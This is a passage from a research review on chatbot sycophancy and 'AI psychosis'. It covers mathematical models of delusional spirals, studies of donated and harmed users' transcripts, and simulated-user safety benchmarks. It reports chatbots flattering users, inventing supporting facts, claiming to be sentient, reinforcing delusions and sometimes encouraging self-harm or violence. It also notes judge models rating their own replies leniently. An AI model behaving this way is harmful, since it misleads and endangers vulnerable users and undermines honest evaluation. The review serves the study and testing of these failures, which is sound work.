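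The strictest standard in the table is more useful for measuring harm than for training an AI, because a researcher can leave some cases undecided, while a developer needs an AI that does something. Researchers could ask people what matters to them before they start using a chatbot, and show them their answers a year later. If what happened to someone was bad by both their earlier and their later values, there is a strong case for calling it harm. If it was bad only by their earlier values, researchers would have to examine how those values changed, for example whether the AI gave accurate information and whether the person heard other views. A randomised group without the chatbot would show how much people's values change anyway.

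### Donated conversations

Research of this kind requires records of the same person over a long period. Companies hold most of these records, but users can donate their own. In Europe, Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and a ChatGPT export includes every message, when the user sent it and which model replied (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers collected such histories from 300 people, who also answered a survey. The records were longer and denser than those in WildChat. With the donors' consent, researchers can read the text themselves and follow one person across many conversations.

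The weakness of donated chats is that donors may not be typical users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which only 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users finished and gave their history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and had lower wellbeing than those who did not. Donors may also hold back the conversations that embarrass them most.

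Many of the chat transcripts people donate can't be used to study their own lives. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) describes 553 donated transcripts of chats with AI companions. Researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 donated conversations from 110 users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgment, appeared in 63 percent of conversations, and observable harm appeared in about 11 percent. These figures are far higher than those for Claude, but they come from companion apps and from people who chose to share their chats, and a single instance of a behaviour was enough to count. Overreliance often appeared without visible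 harm, which supports treating it as a warning sign rather than as harm in itself.

Donated chat histories can also be short. Among the 63 donors in the wider set with usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median covered only 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. A few people supplied most of the long-term evidence. To study gradual change, researchers would need to recruit donors with long histories and survey them more than once. Researchers have also collected chats from people who became delusional while using a chatbot, where the order of the messages matters most.

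## How false beliefs grow in conversation: two mathematical models of the user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models delusional spirals by calculating what follows from assumptions about how a user reasons. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the real conversations of 19 people who experienced delusions while using chatbots, and estimates how strongly each side's messages predict the other's.

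Reported cases prompted both models. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases. Its support group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

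### A user who reasons perfectly

The user in the first model wants to know which of two views is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose they are safe, but she starts out giving each view a 50 percent chance of being true. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
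2. The bot draws two relevant facts, such as two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting whichever view is true and a 2/5 chance of supporting the other.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π, it picks one at random and reports it correctly. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary.
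4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. When the user hears a fact in favour of the false view, she multiplies her odds on that view by the chance of hearing it if the view were true, divided by the chance if it were not:

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5.

Each fact against the false belief divides her odds on it by 1.5. If she has heard n more confirming messages than opposing ones, her odds on the false belief are therefore 1.5ⁿ to 1.

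| Confirming minus opposing messages | Odds on the falsehood | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

The modelled user goes from undecided to more than 99 percent sure of something false once she has received twelve more messages confirming it than opposing it. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" spiral if it happens within 100 rounds, because someone that confident might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

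The bot has no goal of persuading her of either view. The spiral comes from the link between steps 1 and 3. Each confirming message makes her more likely to voice the false view in the next round, and a sycophantic bot then confirms it again. If the bot is always sycophantic (π = 1), the model's rules imply that a user has about a 74 percent chance of ending up convinced of the falsehood when the bot's first reply supports it. The chance rises to about 90 percent once she has received two more messages supporting the falsehood than the truth. Users in the simulations split in the same way, with some quickly becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

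### How often the model produces a spiral

If p is the user's current confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next message supports it is

πp + 0.4(1 − π).

The first part comes from sycophantic replies, which follow her opinion, and the second from impartial ones, which favour the falsehood 40 percent of the time. The conversation starts to push her further into error when this chance exceeds one half, which happens when

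p > 0.4 + 0.1/π.

At π = 0.5 the tipping point is 60 percent confidence, and a single confirming message is enough to reach it. At π = 0.2 it is 90 percent. If π is below about 0.17 there is no tipping point, and the evidence tends to move even a convinced user back towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of roughly 50 to 70 percent for several leading models, though those tests counted agreement in short exchanges about medicine and mathematics.

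The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of conversations. The next table gives the chance of a spiral in a conversation of unlimited length, calculated from the model's rules. Stopping after 100 rounds would slightly lower some of the smaller figures. The last column gives the chance under one of the two remedies they tried.

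| Share of replies that are sycophantic (π) | Bot that can invent facts | Bot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The researchers also simulated a bot that invents facts at random rather than to please the user. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero. At π = 1, the rules imply that about 23 percent of its users would become convinced of the falsehood within 100 rounds. False information therefore misleads some users by itself, and the bot's agreement with the user roughly doubles the share who are misled.

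### A truthful bot and a warned user

The first remedy is a bot that never invents anything but still picks the fact its user will like. A real equivalent would be a chatbot that cites only genuine sources and chooses the agreeable ones. This helps because sometimes both facts support the truth and the bot has nothing to offer in favour of the falsehood. But the chance that at least one of two facts supports the falsehood is

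1 − (3/5)² = 0.64,

compared with 0.4 for a fact picked at random. The user doesn't know that the bot has selected the fact, so she gives it too much weight.

How well users are protected by limiting a bot to true facts depends heavily on how many facts it can choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two for convenience in the simulation, but the internet contains far more on most disputed questions. With ten, a sycophantic bot could find a true fact that supports the falsehood more than 99 percent of the time, and could mislead almost as freely as a bot that invents facts.

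The second remedy is to warn the user. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the bot and the facts. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous and the bot agrees. She would expect agreement 80 percent of the time if she were right and 70 percent if she were wrong, so she multiplies her odds by 8/7 instead of 1.5, and her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50 to only 53 percent. A reply that contradicts her still shifts her odds by the full amount, because the bot contradicts her only when it is being impartial.

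Warned users fell into spirals much less often at every level of sycophancy. Their rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to detect, and the user is right to keep listening to it because some of its replies are informative. But a warned user who correctly decides that her bot is sycophantic stays near 50 percent and learns little about vaccines.

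Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. The truthful sycophant misled a warned user more than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces of sycophancy than invented claims do.

The remaining danger to warned users is small, however. A standard result in probability implies that an undecided user who correctly understands how the bot works can wrongly reach 99 percent confidence in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians", but the high rates in the table are for a user who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a small rate matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

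Real people may also make worse use of a warning than the model's user does. Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made dangerous mathematical discoveries, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Brooks repeatedly asked for "reality checks", according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), but he asked the same chatbot, so its reassurance was not independent evidence.

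### What the ideal user leaves out

The model's user starts out 50 percent confident in the false belief, but few people would be that confident that they are trapped in a false universe. If she starts at 10 percent instead, a bot that always agrees has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading her into a spiral, because she mostly voices the true view and the bot agrees with it. The model therefore explains how an undecided person can become certain, but not how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

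One possible answer is that people reach such ideas by small steps, each seeming plausible after the last. Brooks, for example, began with curiosity about the number pi. Another possible answer is that real chatbots raise grand ideas themselves, whereas the bot in the model only supports what the user has just said.

The user in the model also has no other source of information. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises existing models for leaving out outside influences on the user. Such influence might work slowly in this model. Impartial facts favour the truth only 60 to 40, so it would take 60 such facts, on average, to undo a lead of 12 confirming messages. A real person who learned that the chatbot had been flattering them could immediately discard everything it had told them, which the unwarned user in the model never does.

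*Teacher Knows It Best* describes a model by Gallacher in which the bot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which makes spirals develop faster. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the approach to study how stable and rigid a user's beliefs become. These models describe the mechanism in more detail, but neither shows whether people treat agreeable replies as evidence.

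Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derived a similar prediction and tested it on people. They predicted that a Bayesian user who receives examples chosen to fit a hypothesis will become surer of it without getting closer to the truth. They asked 557 people to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and then received two more sets from an AI agent. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is tempting to guess that they increase by two.

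| Further sets of numbers | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| From GPT-5.1 with no instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For someone who guesses "increasing by two", 8-10-12 is a true example of the rule, but they learn nothing from it. The experiment therefore resembles the case of the truthful sycophant, and the default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The clearest result is the difference between the default chatbot and random examples. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples in how often people discovered the rule could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the experiment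 supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it can produce a delusion.

### Reading the transcripts of nineteen people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the conversations that Mehta and colleagues later modelled. Some participants responded to a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others gave their transcripts through the Human Line Project, which first removed identifying details. The researchers excluded transcripts that contained no sign of delusions. The remaining 19 transcripts contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

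About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, on topics such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another tried to found a church. A third participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

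Moore and colleagues, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 labels for the content of messages and had a Gemini model apply them. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot claimed that the user or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2 percent it presented itself as sentient. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages.

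It's hard to know how unusual these figures are, because the study had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions. The sycophancy figure also includes messages that restate what the user said, which good listeners also do. The link between romantic talk and conversation length may mean that such talk keeps people in a conversation, or that people who are already absorbed turn to romance.

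The responses to people in crisis are worrying even without a comparison. The researchers checked these cases by hand. When users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm (69 messages), the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts (82 messages), it encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 17 percent as the rate of encouragement, apparently because the two rates were mixed up.) Moore told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. A set of labelled messages can support little more than the weaker claim, that chatbots play a role.

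### Four pathways of influence

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, had already proposed that users and chatbots reinforce each other. A user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes surer. The chatbot then bases its next reply partly on the user's stronger statements. To illustrate this, they ran 300 short conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, and found that paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, so this was evidence only about GPT-4o-mini. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

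Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in the real transcripts. They used Moore and colleagues' pipeline to label each message as endorsing a delusion or not. About 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages did. Their model then predicts each label from the earlier ones through four pathways, since a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can influence both the user's later messages and the chatbot's.

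Each pathway has a latent state, z, which is a running total that the researchers infer from the labels. Every delusional message adds to the total, which then fades:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × [z(previous turn) + new delusional messages].

The rate λ determines how quickly influence fades, and the half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns it takes to halve. The model counts only the turns of the party being influenced. Each state is multiplied by a strength, β, and added to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the next message will be delusional. For a message from the user, this gives

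log-odds = baseline + β(chatbot to user) × z(chatbot to user) + β(user to self) × z(user to self),

and the equation for the chatbot has the same form. The last column of the next table adds up the effect of a single delusional message over all later turns, which is β/(e^λ − 1).

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Total effect of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
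| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 4.0 |

The users' influence on the chatbots is strong but brief. It fades once before it first applies, so by the chatbot's next reply the 5.68 has shrunk to about 1.25. For a typical participant, a delusional message from the user still raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7 to 21 percent. After one delusional message from the chatbot, the chance that the user's next message will be delusional rises from 5 to 8 percent.

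The chatbot's influence on the user starts lower but lasts longer. The two are equal after n turns when

5.68 e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 e^(−0.86n),

which gives n = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3.

| Turns after the message | User to chatbot | Chatbot to user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The chatbot's influence on the user therefore overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot between the second and third turns, but by then both have almost disappeared. Summed over all the turns that follow it, one delusional message from the user still affects the chatbot more than one from the chatbot affects the user. Mehta and colleagues nevertheless find that accumulated influence averaged 0.38 from chatbot to user and 0.24 from user to chatbot. This is mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did, so they had more messages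 that could influence the user. The longer half-life of the chatbot's influence isn't enough to explain the difference.

The largest accumulated influence, averaging 1.09, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own replies, so once it has endorsed a delusion, it is more likely to stay consistent by endorsing it again. The bot in the model by Chandra and colleagues has no such memory, and would change its position as soon as the user did. If the estimate is right, making a chatbot less sycophantic may not be enough, because it also has to be able to abandon a position it has taken. Mehta and colleagues propose testing whether chatbots recover after a harmful reply.

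A new conversation should interrupt this process, and the model resets every latent state to zero when one begins. But some users carried the old conversation over. One participant had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations. Users also keep their beliefs between conversations, which the model can't represent because it resets each time. Its half-lives of a few turns measure how long delusions persist within a conversation, but not how they grow over weeks.

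### Whether the chatbot's messages cause the user's

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots merely echo their users by fitting a second version of the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The full version fitted the data much better (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is a test of Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the pasts of both series together predict the second's future better than the second's past alone. This doesn't prove that the first causes the second, because something unmeasured may affect both, as in the year-long surveys of loneliness.

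Suppose a user is entering a manic episode and their conviction is rising for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The model's only measure of that conviction is a yes-or-no label for each message, which can miss it when the user sends something like "go on" or "what next?". If the chatbot echoes the user's general direction, its replies contain information about the user's conviction that the labels miss. The replies would then help predict the user's later messages even if they had no effect on the user.

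The labels may add to the problem, because the model that assigned them was given the three preceding messages as context. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore make an ambiguous answer such as "exactly" look more delusional. About a third of the user messages labelled delusional were false alarms when judged against the majority view of three human raters, but the analysis treats every label as correct. With only 19 people, the estimates of how much individuals differ are rough. Since all 19 had come to harm, the results can't show whether the same loop operates in people who discuss strange ideas with a chatbot and remain well.

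### Delusions that were already forming

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that chatbots give a familiar illness a new form. People with psychosis have long believed that radio or television was sending them messages, and few would conclude that broadcasting caused their psychosis. On this view, someone who develops a delusion about a sentient chatbot might have developed one about something else a generation ago. But they accept an important difference between chatbots and television, which is that a chatbot answers the user and often agrees.

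Some clinical cases fit their view. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of his psychedelic experiences. The chatbot described his symptoms as a spiritual awakening, but the report's title attributes the psychosis to a substance. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots heavily, and that this then makes them worse.

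*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that no reported case establishes that a chatbot caused a delusion. Even the more suggestive cases have other explanations. In the first published case of new psychosis associated with AI, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any population that large would show such signs without a chatbot, so the figure is a better measure of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of the harm ChatGPT does.

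The name Dohnány and colleagues chose for their proposal is also disputed. In a classic *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot can't be psychotic, and that nobody knows what diagnosis most people in the reported cases would receive. Augustin and colleagues keep the comparison only as a metaphor for two parties drifting away from reality with nobody to correct them.

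They also make the disagreement easier to test by distinguishing two roles a chatbot may play. It may act as an amplifier, worsening symptoms that someone already has, or as a catalyst, bringing on new ones in someone who was well. Carlbring and Andersson mainly doubt that chatbots create a new kind of illness, which is compatible with amplification. The model by Chandra and colleagues is closer to the catalyst case, since its user has no illness and makes no errors of reasoning. We can't tell the two roles apart from the transcripts, because they come without diagnoses and often don't cover a person's whole history with the chatbot.

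Augustin and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients with unusual beliefs how long and how intensively they have used chatbots, and whether they have lost sleep because of it. They also suggest using chat transcripts as a record of how the beliefs developed. Researchers could compare the dates in those transcripts with medical records and accounts from family members. If signs of illness usually appeared before heavy use began, that would count against the idea that chatbots make healthy people delusional, though chatbots could still have made the illness worse.

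## Simulated users in safety tests

Mehta and colleagues modelled the transcripts of 19 people who had already come to harm by the time anyone studied their conversations. To test how a chatbot would treat vulnerable users before any of them use it, researchers have a second language model play the user.

The simulated user is a language model that follows written instructions the chatbot under test never receives. The instructions describe a persona, such as a depressed man who has stopped going to work, and a goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree that he is better off alone. The simulated user writes the first message, and the two alternate until they reach a turn limit or the simulated user stops. A turn is usually one message from the user and the reply to it. A third language model, the judge, then scores each reply, the whole conversation or both against a list of criteria. Researchers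 often run the same persona several times because a chatbot's replies vary.

Unlike a fixed script, a simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot writes, but this means no two chatbots have quite the same conversation.

### SIM-VAIL: 30 users and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test for chatbot replies that would help most people but worsen a particular person's illness. Reassurance comforts many users, for example, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may seek it repeatedly and become less able to tolerate doubt.

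Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also wants one of six things from the chatbot: agreement with a belief, support for a risky action, reassurance, a close relationship, help in playing down symptoms, or admiration for an extreme state such as mania. These combine into 30 profiles. Every profile talked to nine chatbots three times each, which gives

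5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810

conversations of up to ten turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. The researchers told it to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. It could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations and Sonnet 4.5 scored single turns, both from 1 to 10. The 13 scales the researchers analysed included overall concern, encouragement of self-harm and dependence on the chatbot.

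Overall concern was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. It also depended on what the user wanted. For example, simulated users with OCD mostly received safe replies, except when they sought a close relationship with the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Mentally healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly safer replies, so the requests alone don't explain the scores.

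Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, with Grok as the exception.

Sonnet 4.5's first place should be treated with some caution, because the same model played the users. When GPT-5 was both user and judge, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that this rules out favouritism, since 1.9 is still better than GPT-5's 3.02. But they tested only Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the other chatbots might also have scored differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models score their own replies more leniently than other models do, which affects the turn-by-turn results, where Sonnet 4.5 judged itself. The whole-conversation scores are more secure, because a judge from another company, GPT-5.2, gave very similar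 scores (a correlation of 0.91 on a combined measure of risk).

### Why risk rises during a conversation

Concern increased from turn to turn, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. The groups overlap considerably, scoring 0.32 on a common measure of separation where 1 is perfect, so the patterns are a convenient description rather than four distinct types.

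A score may rise because the chatbot is getting worse, because the simulated user is pushing harder, or both. Two further experiments help to separate these explanations. In each of around 500 conversations, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern. (At least 60 percent of all the conversations contained such a reply.) In one experiment, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one and had the chatbot reply again. In the other, they replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue.

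Both changes made the next reply safer, but the calmer user message had a much larger effect. The published statistics imply an average improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations of the change after a calmer user message, and 0.4 after a safer chatbot reply. The comparison is rough because another user message came between the safer reply and the next one. Concern stayed about 0.4 points lower over the five turns after the safer reply, with no significant sign of the effect fading. A bad reply therefore makes later ones somewhat worse, as the researchers expected, but most of the immediate risk depended on what the user had just written.

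### How far doctors agreed with the judge

The claim of clinical validation rests mainly on 27 doctors, who rated 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. Their ratings of concern correlated with the automatic judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but the doctors did not agree with each other very much. Seventeen of the doctors did not give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed better, at 0.73, with a psychiatrist who rated 270 whole conversations, but that psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, helped design the test.

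The doctors rated 80 percent of the user messages as at least broadly plausible and only 1 percent as clearly artificial. But they judged one message at a time, so their ratings can't show whether a simulated user behaves like a person over ten turns.

SIM-VAIL also accesses the chatbots through the interface that companies provide for programmers. The apps most people use may add their own instructions, safety filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two kinds of access in 20-turn conversations. Because SIM-VAIL's simulated users try to provoke failures, its scores are most useful for finding weaknesses and comparing chatbots. They can't show how often real users encounter these failures.

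### Three tests with different aims

Other simulated-user tests address different questions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers many kinds of benefit and harm. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on suicidal thoughts. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a delusion changes how a chatbot responds to distress.

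| Test | Simulated users | Turn limit | What the judge scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Teenagers and adults in matched scenarios | 6 | 809 specific behaviours, each present or absent | Chatbots avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of evaluations |
| VERA-MH | 100 people, 90 of them at some risk of suicide | 30 | Five aspects of each conversation, through up to 35 questions | The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other |
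| *Lost in Delusion* | 30 people, each with and without a delusion | 16 | Confirming delusions, enabling harm and directing users to help | Some chatbots offered much less help when the user was delusional |

ImpactBench takes its 809 behaviours from 26 existing or newly contributed benchmarks. One group of behaviours concerns learning, where guiding a student's reasoning counts as beneficial and completing the task without teaching counts as harmful. Ten models each had six conversations per behaviour, for a total of 48,540. They showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the evaluations that tested for a benefit and avoided the harm in 53.1 percent of those that tested for one.

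The judge's verdict matched the majority of experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. If the experts were right and the judge erred equally often in both directions, the true rates would be about 78 percent for benefits and 55 percent for avoided harms. Such errors matter less for describing an overall pattern than for ranking two models a few points apart. Six turns are enough to observe a chatbot doing a student's work but too few to observe the student losing a skill, so evidence linking the two has to come from human experiments such as the mathematics trial.

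VERA-MH has fewer goals and more detailed personas. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30 percent high, 30 percent medium, 30 percent low and 10 percent none. The personas also differ in age, isolation, money worries, access to care and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. The software assigned these traits independently of one another, which covers many combinations but doesn't reflect how problems such as debt and isolation tend to occur together.

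Belli and colleagues give the judge a flow chart of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious failures, instead of asking for an overall impression. A "yes" identifies the failure and ends that part of the assessment. A developer can learn, for example, that a chatbot noticed a warning sign but never asked about suicide. Clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77 on a scale corrected for chance, and the judge agreed with them at least as well. Agreement was much closer than among SIM-VAIL's doctors, though the clinicians had trained with the scoring guide and rated whole conversations.

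### What a delusion changes

Aquilina and colleagues collected 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions and had Claude Opus 4.6 combine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Each person believes that the AI is sentient or godlike, depends on it emotionally, or has a spiritual mission. Over 16 turns, they move from casual conversation through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of harming themselves or others. A matched version of each person goes through the same distress without a delusion.

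This control matters because a chatbot that handles a delusional user badly might handle any distressed user badly. When the simulated user had no delusion, the judge found that each of the six models confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6 percent of replies. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B reached 41 percent and three smaller open-weight models reached 53 to 61 percent.

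The smaller models also became less likely to direct the user to help. In the final phase, for example, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37 percent of replies to distressed users without delusions and 8 percent of replies to delusional ones. Yet the models could detect the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88 percent of the final turns, with or without a delusion. The two strongest models and Llama-3.3-70B directed delusional users to help more often than those without delusions.

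Longer runs of replies that validated the user's feelings went with fewer offers of help in both versions. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer offers only when the user was delusional (a correlation of −0.44, against +0.26 without a delusion), so sympathy alone doesn't explain the failures. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the chatbot to change course later. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model that handles delusions badly would both accept premises and fail to offer help.

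### Remedies tried on simulated users

The researchers then tried seven remedies on the four models that had failed. Five added a step before each reply, in which the model rated the user's distress, checked for delusional beliefs, wrote itself advice on how to respond, or combined either check with advice. The other two were a summary of the conversation and a permanent safety instruction.

Checking for distress seems an obvious remedy, and it worked for users without delusions. It multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. For delusional users, however, the estimates imply a multiplier of

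0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97,

which is almost no change. Summaries made matters worse by reducing offers of help, perhaps because they repeated the delusion to the model just before it replied.

Of the remedies tested, only a check for delusional beliefs followed by advice significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions. It also narrowed the gap in offers of help but did not close it. A delusion multiplied the odds of an offer by 0.43 without a remedy and by about 0.71 with this one, though the improvement specific to delusional users could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

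Even this remedy works only if the model detects the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of turns from distressed users without delusions. The comparison between remedies is also flawed because the simulated user reacts to every reply, so a remedy that leads to easier messages early on will look better later. Fixed scripts avoid this problem. Aquilina and colleagues suggest giving every version of the model the same recorded conversation up to a certain point and comparing only the next reply.

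Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tested a related remedy but measured the user's language instead of the chatbot's. GPT-5-nano imitated Reddit users, using five posts from each, and talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. A classifier scored how closely each message resembled posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. The scores rose for imitations of people who had often posted in such forums, and stayed level or fell for imitations of matched people who had not. The rise was much smaller when the chatbot adapted its replies to the current score.

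It's unclear what the rise shows about real people, because GPT-5-nano wrote the user's messages, and any change in them is its prediction of how such a person would respond. Some of the forums were also about depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself that can occur without any false belief. The remedy changed the simulated conversations, but researchers would need to test it with real users to learn whether it changes beliefs.

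### The effect of a long history

Mehta and colleagues proposed testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, with a much longer conversation history than the simulated-user tests used. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked to GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun helping Lee record evidence for his belief.

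The researchers then gave this conversation to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's side. They added a new message from Lee, for example about stopping his medication or hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist. Each model replied to 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116 turns. It replied to four more with the full history only. People scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour without knowing which model had written them.

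| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
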